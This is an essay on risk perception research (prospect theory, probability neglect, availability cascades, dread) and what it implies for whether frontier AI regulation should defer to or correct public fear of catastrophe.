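# Should AI Policy Correct or Follow Public Fear of Rare Catastrophes?

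## What it means to overweight a rare catastrophe

Governments that write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have to decide how much weight to give public fear of a disaster that has never happened. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Specialists disagree about how likely that is. Strict rules would slow down a useful technology, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. Loose rules would leave any danger in place.

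People who want policy to correct public fear usually start from the claim that the public overreacts to rare and vivid dangers. Psychologists and economists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, mostly with small gambles in laboratories, and in their work "overreacting" covers at least four things. Overestimation is believing that an event is more probable than the evidence supports. Probability weighting is giving a probability more or less influence on a choice than it would have under expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Probability neglect is reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. Dread, in research on risk perception, is the combination of perceived lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences that makes a danger seem greater to the public.

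Imagine a town below an old dam, with good evidence that the dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing this century. One resident overestimates the risk, believing the chance is one in twenty. Her husband accepts the engineers' figure but would pay as much for repairs as someone guided by expected value would pay to remove a chance of eight in a thousand, which is probability weighting. Their neighbor would pay about the same whether the chance were one in a thousand or one in ten, which is neglect. The schoolteacher has the figure right and changes her mind in proportion when it changes, but she still fears the dam more than the local road, which will kill just as many people over the century. She feels dread because the dam would kill them all in one night and nothing they did would help.

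A pollster would probably record all four people as "very concerned". Better evidence about the dam would change the mind of the woman who overestimates the risk, and perhaps nobody else's. People disagree about whether the other three are making a mistake or have preferences that a government ought to respect.

Some known causes of overestimation have little to do with evidence. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, cite support theory, which holds that people judge a general risk as more probable once someone lists its parts. A warning that secondhand smoke harms health sounds less alarming than one that lists sudden infant death, asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease. Merely asking people to imagine an event can also raise their estimate of its likelihood. A campaigner who lists five ways AI might kill people would presumably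 raise the judged probability without adding any evidence. The list may still make people's estimates more accurate if they had forgotten some of those ways. Checking whether it does requires a sound estimate for comparison, and specialists do not agree on one for AI.

### The weighting function

Probability weighting has the most exact theory behind it. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) models how people actually choose between gambles. In the model, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which replaces the outcome's probability. Researchers infer this weight from people's choices, and it can differ from what people believe. Someone may act as if a 1 percent chance were a 4 percent chance while correctly saying that it is 1 percent.

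In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight that people attach to the probability p of a loss:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.69

If g were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The further g falls below 1, the more the curve lifts small probabilities and flattens large ones. For a 1 percent risk, 0.01 to the power 0.69 is 0.0417, and 0.99 to the power 0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397, so a 1 percent risk gets a weight of about 4 percent. The same steps for other probabilities give these figures:

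| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |

The last column roughly doubles with every tenfold fall in probability. When p is tiny, the formula's denominator is almost 1, so the weight is close to p^0.69, and dividing p by ten divides the weight by only about five.

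Suppose a regulator can adopt a safety measure that cuts the chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and a second measure that would cut it to zero. The second measure is worth one ninth as much as the first by expected value. It is worth more than a quarter as much by the decision weights in the table, because the first measure lowers the weight from 4.0 to 0.84 percent and the second lowers it from 0.84 percent to zero. People who weigh risks this way will pay a lot to eliminate the last small risk. Tversky and Kahneman thought that overweighting small probabilities helps explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

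The evidence for the curve is thinner than its fame suggests. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom completed three one-hour sessions at a computer. The students chose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure gains or losses, until the experimenters could tell which sure amount felt equal to the gamble. The median student judged a 1 percent chance of losing $400 equal to a sure loss of $14, three and a half times the expected loss of $4. For a 1 percent chance of losing $200, the median was $3, against an expected loss of $2. The fitted model predicts about $10 and $5, so the answers at 1 percent differ considerably from it. Tversky and Kahneman called their formula a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and the bottom three rows of the table fall outside that range.

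They also warned that the curve is not well-behaved near its ends, where very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". So the theory allows two opposite reactions to a remote catastrophe. Two people might both believe that AI has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, yet one might act as if the chance were eight in a thousand while the other treated it as zero. The theory would fit a country with a lot of alarm and a lot of indifference, but it would also fit almost any other country, which limits what one can learn from the fit.

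One objection is that the experiments used small stakes, but this may matter less than it seems. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment at Beijing University in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session. The students still priced a 5 percent chance of winning at roughly three times its expected value. Those stakes are far smaller than a catastrophe's, though, and the theory also has a curve for the size of outcomes, which has the opposite effect. The median student's sense of a loss grew with the amount lost to the power 0.88. If that exponent held at any scale (nobody has shown that it does), a loss a million times larger than another would feel only about 190,000 times worse. Someone could give too much weight to the chance of a catastrophe and still care too little about it overall, because they do not feel the full difference between a million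 deaths and a billion.

Another reason not to apply the 4 percent figure to AI is that the students saw their probabilities on a screen, whereas nobody can show the public a known probability of AI catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman expected weights to differ with the source of the uncertainty, and concluded that different domains call for different weighting functions. For example, people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of red and green balls than on one with an unknown mix. Nobody has measured the weighting function for AI.

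### Money and electric shocks

In the formula above, the weight depends only on the probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that it also depends on feelings about the outcome. They compared prizes that stir emotion with prizes that do not. People preferred the unemotional prize when both were certain but the emotional one when both were unlikely, as if lowering the probability had reduced the emotional prize's appeal much less.

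Their test with electric shocks had the starkest result. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that might cost them $20 or might give them a shock. Some were told the chance of the bad outcome was 1 percent, others 99 percent. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* reports that the median price to avoid the shock was $7 at a 1 percent chance and $10 at a 99 percent chance. The risk was 99 times as high, but the price was only 1.43 times as high. For the $20 penalty, the price was 18 times as high.

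Someone who went by expected value and would pay $10 to escape a nearly certain shock would pay about ten cents to escape a 1 percent chance of one. Ordinary probability weighting does not come close to explaining $7. The 1992 formula gives the two probabilities weights of about 4 percent and 95 percent, a ratio of 24, which is close to the ratio for money but far from the ratio for shocks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern probability neglect. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) defines it as the tendency to disregard the small probability that a harm will occur when the risk sets off strong emotions.

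Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, studied what people do when they neglect a probability. They asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve drug side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, for instance one with a 15 percent chance of fever and one with a 10 percent chance of insomnia. They also chose between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with the sum of money the same student had named for it. The two sets of choices were equivalent by each student's own valuations, but the students reversed their preference between the two versions 46 percent of the time. They picked the option with the better expected value in 49 percent of the drug problems and 61 percent of the money problems.

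Pachur and colleagues then fitted simple decision rules to each student's choices. For money, people commonly traded off the size of a loss against its probability. For side effects, more of them followed a rule of ignoring probabilities and picking the option with the milder worst outcome. In another study, the researchers tracked which information people looked up and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were medical. If that is right, a steeper weighting curve would misrepresent probability neglect, which is a different way of choosing.

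The finding is not secure, however. *A shocking experiment* (2007) had people make a series of choices between lotteries over real electric shocks. It estimated the same Tversky-Kahneman formula and got parameters similar to those for losses of money, which would mean that people weight the chance of a shock much as they weight the chance of losing money. The study designs might explain the different results. Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants each heard one probability, with nothing to compare it to, while people who face many lotteries in a row will almost certainly notice that the odds vary. If so, people neglect a probability mostly when they see it on its own, which is how most people encounter the news that AI might destroy humanity.

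If probability neglect governs reactions to AI, people should worry about as much when they hear an estimate of 0.1 percent as when they hear 10 percent. Specialists' disagreement over the number would then matter little to the public, and a regulator who cut the danger tenfold would get hardly any credit. People would also not become more alarmed if new evidence raised the estimate from 1 percent to 10 percent, so they might then react too little.

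All this assumes that the thought of an AI catastrophe stirs strong feeling, which isn't obvious. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, objected that nearly all theories of choice describe a calculation and give emotion no role of its own. An electric shock is a small pain that anyone can picture, while human extinction is an abstraction. Extinction may still stir strong feeling because it has each ingredient of dread, since no individual could control it, it would be fatal, and it would happen to everyone together. Films also help people picture it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, brought up "Terminator" and said that people relate to it, though his main worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

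### Reading about a risk and living with it

In nearly all the experiments so far, people read the probabilities on a page or a screen. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied what happens when people have to find them out for themselves. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three problems each from a set of six. Half the students read a description of the options. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, could click each as often as they liked to see what came up, and then chose one to play for real money.

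In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. Among students who read the description, 64 percent took the sure loss, as people do when they overweight a rare disaster. Only 28 percent of the students who had clicked the buttons did. Across the six problems, the share of students choosing the better option differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people underweight rare events.

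The main reason is that a small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Students clicked a median of 15 times per problem, split over both buttons. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a thousand people who each draw 20 times from a box where the rare event has a 10 percent chance. About 285 of them will see it exactly twice, matching its probability, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. In the experiment, 78 percent of students, averaged over the problems, saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all twelve students who had seen the loss too rarely chose the gamble, compared with six of the other thirteen. Recent clicks also mattered, and a rare event is less likely than a common one to have come up recently. The second half of a student's sample predicted the final choice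 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

Much of this "underweighting", then, comes from what people believe and has little to do with decision weights. A student who never drew the big loss did not know it existed. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed that reliance on small samples was the largest cause of the gap between choices from description and choices from experience. In about a third of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, at least one possible outcome had never come up. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and in those choices it grew as the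 rare event became rarer. When both options were gambles, it nearly vanished on one of the measures.

Some of the gap remained even when researchers nearly eliminated sampling error, so small samples do not explain all of it. But the evidence on decision weights, meaning the weight people give to the frequencies they have actually seen, is mixed. Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses that found underweighting and 14 that found overweighting. People who learn from experience often choose as if rare events were rarer than they are, but it is much less certain that experience inverts the weighting curve.

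### A disaster outside everyone's experience

Hertwig and Wulff apply these results to real dangers by asking whether a person has descriptions of the danger, experience of it, both or neither. Someone who has only descriptions, such as a first-time parent reading about a vaccine's side effects, should tend to overweight the rare harm. A doctor who relies on experience with her own patients should tend to underweight it. Two to sixteen children in 10,000 have a seizure with fever after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. At the lower rate, the doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a case, and about 23,000 to be nearly sure of seeing one.

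People have a kind of experience with disasters that have not happened, because they remember the days on which nothing went wrong. This may offset the tendency to overweight a catastrophe from AI, which people know only from description. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in March 1944. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone of greatest danger, and they stay there despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of cash to move. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude model of their state of mind. Under this rule, a person who has seen n quiet days in a row puts the chance of another quiet day at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is more than 0.999 after twenty years.

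People who use AI every day also live through many days without a catastrophe. According to Hertwig and Wulff, people often rely on experience over description when the two conflict, and a warning influences them less when it follows a run of safe experiences than when it comes first. Concern about catastrophe might therefore fade as AI becomes familiar, even if the danger stays the same or grows. A safe record is weak evidence about a more capable model that nobody has used yet. It is even weaker evidence about a disaster that would leave no survivors, because anyone able to check the record will find no such disaster in it.

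A serious accident would probably push the other way, at least for a time. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named for the cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and never goes near a stove again. But they also cite a study of 1,300 settlements hit by major floods, where respect for the water had waned by the second generation and people moved back toward the river. Sometimes a smaller disaster of the same kind is enough to teach people. South Koreans had grown used to North Korea's missile tests, 147 of them between 1984 and March 2020, and mostly ignored them. But they reacted quickly to COVID-19, probably because an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had frightened the country in 2015. By analogy, AI accidents well short of catastrophe might shape public fear more than warnings do.

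Hertwig and Wulff think that research on the gap offers no guidance where people have neither experience nor a description of the probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, where people can name the outcomes but cannot put well-founded probabilities on them. AI catastrophe seems to fall somewhere between this and the case of the anxious parent, because there are plenty of descriptions but none comes with a probability that specialists agree on. To show that people overestimate or overweight a danger, a critic needs a figure for how large the danger is. Probability neglect is much easier to test, because an experimenter can tell different groups different figures, none of which has to be right, and see whether their answers change.

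## The case for correcting public fear

People who want policy to correct public fear think that a sound estimate exists for most dangers and that specialists have it. They argue that elected officials give in to the public's exaggerated fears of vivid dangers to keep their seats. The government then spends money and restricts people's freedom to reduce small dangers while neglecting larger ones. Because they think specialists judge the size of dangers better than the public does, they want policy to rest on estimated risk (the danger as specialists calculate or judge it) rather than perceived risk (the danger as the public judges it). This technocratic view would leave decisions about risk to specialists and shield them from public pressure.

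### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein ran an experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago to test whether people misjudge vivid dangers. He asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, with seven options from $0 to $800 or more. He randomly divided the students into four groups. Two groups considered a risk of one in a million, and two considered a risk of one in 100,000. At each risk level, one group also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs.

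| Description of the cancer | Average price, risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Average price, risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 (median $25) | $194 (median $100) |
| Gruesome | $133 (median $100) | $241 (median $100) |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the average price by 173 percent among students who read the plain description and by 81 percent among those who read the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted a gap in that direction, but the gap was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. With only about 20 students in each group, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

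The experiment better supports a broader claim, that people respond too weakly to the size of small risks even when nobody describes them vividly. Across both descriptions, students offered an average of $104 to remove the smaller risk and $221 to remove the larger one. Someone guided by expected value would pay about ten times as much to remove the larger risk.

A government that followed the students' answers would spend more than three times as much to prevent an expected death from a one-in-a-million risk as from a one-in-100,000 risk. If a million people each paid $71 to remove the smaller risk, they would spend $71 million to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each paid $194 to remove the larger risk, they would spend about $19 million to prevent one. The payments were hypothetical, however, and Sunstein thinks that people may pay more attention to the odds in real markets.

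He also cites an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who gave people two conflicting accounts of a danger, one from the government and one from industry. People gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever side it came from. If people respond to conflicting accounts of AI risk the same way, the most pessimistic specialists will influence public fear more than other specialists do, even if they are a small minority.

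### How an alarm spreads

In these experiments, people judged risks on their own, but most people learn about distant dangers from one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this can amplify fear. People tend to judge an event as more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. After a frightening event, some people say they are alarmed, and others who know little about the danger take this as evidence and become alarmed too. People with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous or foolish. As doubts disappear from conversation and the news, examples of the danger come to mind even more easily, and the alarm spreads further. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

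Suppose two neighbors say a waste dump is causing cancer. A third doubts it but pretends to agree because he is afraid of looking heartless. A fourth hears all three, assumes they cannot all be wrong, and becomes alarmed. She would have stayed calm if she had known what the third neighbor thought.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. The canal site became a school and a playground, and developers built more than 200 houses in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several years of heavy rain. In 1978 newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a resident, who went door to door and organized protests. The state health commissioner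 declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at state expense.

In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not yet sent it to other scientists for review. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. The total had reached $13.6 billion by 1994. Yet when the EPA analyzed 6,000 samples from the evacuated area and other places, it reported no evidence of contamination at Love Canal, and follow-up health studies found no abnormal trends among residents. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved that the site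 posed a significant risk to anyone.

In a second alarm, over apples, estimates of the risk differed widely. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television program *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Apples disappeared from stores and school lunchrooms, and the industry in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA estimated the risk at one in 111,000 and later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000. A United Nations panel found no danger, though Kuran and Sunstein also cite an article that defended the science behind the alarm.

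These stories are persuasive partly because they are vivid. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein "plead guilty" to exploiting the habit they describe. They chose cases that fit the theory and did not count how many cascades have drawn attention to real dangers, though they accept that some do. They also think a cascade can hide a danger. If people who warn about global warming get a reputation as fanatics, others who share the worry will keep it to themselves. How a belief spread therefore does not settle whether it is true. Someone who calls public fear of AI a cascade still needs separate evidence about the danger, such as the EPA's soil tests at Love Canal.

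### What misplaced fear costs

Politicians have little reason to resist an alarm. Kuran and Sunstein point out that none wants to seem soft on dangers to children. Members of Congress work in committees that each deal with only some of the risks, and they rarely admit in public that safety rules put a price on a life. According to Sunstein, the EPA estimated that its ban on asbestos pipe would save three lives over thirteen years, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life. A federal court struck down the agency's asbestos rule.

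Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the American government could save another 60,000 lives a year without spending more. They note that poor diet causes far more cancers than abandoned waste sites, but it got almost no attention as a national problem while worry about Love Canal was soaring.

Protection against one danger can also increase another, a problem known as a risk-risk trade-off. When TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, rumors of terrorism spread although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. A White House commission proposed new security measures within 45 days, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the measures may have caused deaths, because they made flying slower and more expensive and so would have led some travelers to drive, which is far more dangerous.

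The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to estimate the deaths from a similar shift after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. His first estimate, reported in Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, was that 353 more people died on American roads in the last three months of 2001 than the average for the same months of the previous five years. That is more than the 266 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes. Gigerenzer's *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) found that interstate traffic stayed higher for a year after the attacks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fear and Driving Opportunity Motivated Changes in Driving Behavior After 9/11* reports that about 1,600 more people than expected died on the roads in that year.

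The number of extra deaths depends on what one takes as normal. Sivak and Flannagan used the change in road deaths between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001, and estimated 1,018 extra deaths for the three months that Gigerenzer had first studied. A comment on his first paper, also called *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, argued that his design could not test whether fear of flying caused the extra deaths. It also suggested that he had committed the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. The totals do not show whether the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown.

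Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's *9/11, Act II* (2012) compared regions. The length of a region's highway system and its closeness to New York City predicted how much driving changed after the attacks, and the change in driving predicted the change in road deaths. This evidence still comes from totals, but it is harder to explain without a shift from planes to cars. Researchers could at least attempt to count the deaths caused by such a shift because the government records miles driven and road deaths.

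### Breyer's corps of officials

A government can move effort from small dangers to large ones only if someone has the authority to compare them. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court the following year, argued that public fear of cancer-causing substances and the government's ineffective responses to it reinforced each other, and that courts could not break this circle. He proposed giving that authority to an independent agency with a clear mission, considerable prestige and a say in many risk programs. Joshua Stein, a lawyer who reviewed the book, describes the agency's staff as an elite corps of respected career officials who would balance health and safety risks and the costs and benefits of reducing them. The agency could, for example, move money from cleaning the soil at an empty site to helping people stop smoking.

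The proposal came up at Breyer's confirmation hearings in 1994. A review that shares the book's title, *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1994), recounts that Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Stephen Williams, another reviewer, admired Breyer's account of what was wrong with regulation, but repeated a remark that Breyer's solution to most problems was to give them to a room full of people as smart as he was. Voters could not directly remove the corps's members. The corps would also need the public's trust most when the public was sure the corps was wrong.

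Kuran and Sunstein would not go as far. They want a committee in Congress that ranks risks, outside scientists who review the evidence behind regulations, and a public website that lists the probabilities of various dangers. They would also give more power to the White House office that reviews regulations, though that office answers to a president who also has to please voters. They reject government by specialists alone. They write that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, bicycles should not necessarily come first, because people may have good reasons to find one risk less acceptable than another.

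Advocates of correction would protect policy from false beliefs but let it reflect values that people still hold after careful thought. The two are hard to tell apart. Sunstein thinks that when the public fears a danger that experts do not, the cause is more often probability neglect than a difference in values. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) criticizes this view for overlooking the role of culture.

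### The "moral panic" over AI

Several commentators applied the argument to AI in September 2026. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI could "destroy humanity". He urged politicians to resist this fear, citing Edmund Burke's view that a representative betrays voters if he gives up his own judgment for their opinion. Hammer accepted that some rules are necessary, but wrote that an industry-wide shutdown of innovation would be "nothing short of suicidal".

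Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argued that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats from AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security, and thinks a comprehensive AI law would treat these uses as one thing. His argument fits a program that reads X-rays better than it fits frontier AI, because a hospital, a bank and an army may all use the same frontier model, and each field's regulator would see only part of what it can do.

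Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction will miss real risks, such as the damage AI could do to the economy and society as it changes how people work and communicate. Kuran and Sunstein similarly complained that fear of waste dumps drew attention away from poor diet.

Hammer gives no figure for the danger and relies on comparisons with the Salem witch trials and the COVID-19 lockdowns. In his poll, 63 percent said that AI has the potential to destroy humanity, which someone could believe while thinking the chance is one in 10,000. He describes a "sea change" in opinion in less than a year, but the earlier poll he cites asked about support for data centers. He also points out that eugenics was once popular, but many scientists of the time promoted it, so the example also counts against trusting experts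 over the public.

The alarm over AI also started differently from the alarms over Love Canal and Alar, which activists and reporters raised while government scientists tried to calm people down. Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it. Hammer blames Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for helping to spread the panic, and suspects another AI executive, Elon Musk, of wanting rules that would hold back competitors. Some warnings may well be self-serving, but the advice to trust specialists does not help much when specialists disagree.

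Still, the commentators are right that caution can do harm, and the public may overlook that harm for the reason Kuran and Sunstein give. If strict AI rules delay a new drug, the patients who die waiting will never know that AI could have helped them, so no example comes to mind. The same goes for people whose wages would have risen if businesses had adopted better tools sooner.

Suppose a rule would delay by one year a medical advance that saves 10,000 lives a year. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the rule saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a thousand. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the rule needs to lower that chance by only about one in 800,000. Anyone who calls a rule excessive is therefore claiming something about how much it lowers the danger, and for AI that claim is hard to check.

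### Whether specialists judge better

If specialists share the public's biases, shielding them from the public will not keep those biases out of policy. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied the cleanup of 130 hazardous waste sites under the Superfund law and found that officials' target risk levels depended largely on political factors and on biases in how the officials perceived risk. The officials showed signs of the availability heuristic and of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. They also did not distinguish between risks to current residents of a site and risks to people who might live there one day. Political factors affected how much they spent per case of cancer averted, especially at the sites where spending was least efficient.

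The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports on a companion study of 150 sites by the same researchers. Only 14 of the sites had residents. At 101 of the 145 sites where cleanup would avert any cancer, it would cost more than $100 million per case averted.

Defenders of the technocratic view can answer that nobody had shielded these officials from politics. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) explain in *How costly is "clean"?* that Congress passed a law in 1986 directing the EPA to pursue permanent remedies with strict cleanup standards. The Wilson Quarterly adds that Congress wanted to stop the Reagan administration from favoring polluters. An official who spent heavily on an empty site may have been obeying Congress, which had set up the program after the alarm over Love Canal. On this reading, the waste is a reason to create something like Breyer's corps.

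The answer accounts for political influence better than for the other biases. Hamilton and Viscusi trace part of the cost to cautious assumptions that the agency itself chose, and no law protects an official against anchoring. Viscusi and Gayer give more examples of government policies that suffer from both behavioral and political biases. Kuran and Sunstein concede that scientists also have biases and agendas, and may hide their doubts during a cascade for the same reasons as everyone else. They suggest letting scientists review the evidence anonymously, but admit that this would not guarantee objectivity.

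Specialists can be biased and still be worth listening to if they judge risks better than the public does. Breyer's officials would have one clear advantage over the people who clean up waste sites, because they would see many dangers together instead of dealing mainly with one. But seeing risks together does not always correct people's judgment. Sunstein cites a study in which people considered two reductions in the risk of serious injury and would pay only 20 percent more for the one that was three times as large.

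The specialists who assessed the risks of Love Canal and Alar had soil samples and animal tests, and later studies could show where they had gone wrong. Those who estimate the chance of a catastrophe from frontier AI have no past catastrophes to check their estimates against. Kuran and Sunstein mention research finding that when events are especially hard to predict, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than laypeople who understand how little they know.

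## The case for treating concern as a democratic signal

In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon began to suspect that the public and specialists were answering different questions when they judged a danger. The advice to trust specialists assumes instead that both groups are answering the same question and that the public gets it wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, to judge the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies, including handguns, bicycles, vaccinations and nuclear power. The members also rated each one on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

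The group then gave the same list to 40 League members, 30 college students, 25 business and professional people from a service organization called the Active Club, and 15 professional risk assessors. Paul Slovic later published the rankings in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. In this selection, 1 is the riskiest of the thirty and 30 the least risky.

| Hazard | League members | Students | Active Club | Specialists |
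|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The specialists' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year, while the laypeople's ratings followed it much less closely. Ignorance of the death toll explains only part of the difference. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk on the list, yet gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. For a disastrous year, many of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from it.

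All four groups gave similar ratings on the nine qualities. The specialists agreed with the laypeople that the risks of nuclear power were involuntary, hard to control, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but they did not count these qualities when asked how risky it was. So the two sides disagreed partly about what "risk" covers. They also disagreed about how likely a disaster was, since most specialists thought one on the scale the public imagined was extremely unlikely. We cannot tell from the rankings how much of the gap came from each disagreement.

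Many of the qualities were correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions in a large set of ratings. In a later study of 81 hazards and 18 qualities, two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which here also included whether the people who bear the risk get the benefits. The other was unknown risk, meaning whether a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to do harm and poorly understood by science. Dread better predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Neither dimension predicted the specialists' ratings well. The study is too old to include frontier AI, which would presumably score high on both dimensions.

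These studies used small, nationally unrepresentative groups and mostly analyzed averages, which describe hazards better than they describe people. Fear may also have influenced the ratings. Slovic later found, with Ali Alhakami, that people who think a technology is very risky tend to think it has few benefits, though the two need not go together in reality. Someone might call nuclear power uncontrollable because she dislikes it. In that case the nine qualities would partly be results of alarm, and a government could not treat them simply as reasons for it.

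### What a small accident can reveal

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why events that specialists consider minor often cause strong public concern and large social and economic effects. Slovic's answer was that some accidents have signal value, meaning they are informative about future accidents. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few others, because people know roughly how trains fail and how often. A small mishap in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause widespread fear even if it hurts nobody, because it suggests that the people in charge do not understand the system.

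A person who reasons perfectly would react in the same way. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that engineers misunderstand a new kind of plant. If they do, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 each year. If they understand it well, the chance is 1 in 100,000. She therefore puts the yearly risk at about 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that harmless accidents happen in 20 percent of years at a badly understood plant and in 1 percent of years at a well understood one. If a harmless accident then happens, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the engineers misunderstand the plant from 5 percent to 51 percent. The yearly risk of disaster rises to about 1 in 200, so she is right to be ten times as worried even though nobody was hurt.

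Each quiet year should also reassure her a little. A single year without an accident lowers her suspicion only from 5 percent to about 4 percent. After the accident, it would take about fourteen quiet years to bring her suspicion back to where it began. With these numbers, a careful statistician would lose confidence quickly and regain it slowly, as people often complain the public does. But someone who is alarmed by every accident and never reassured by a good record is making a mistake.

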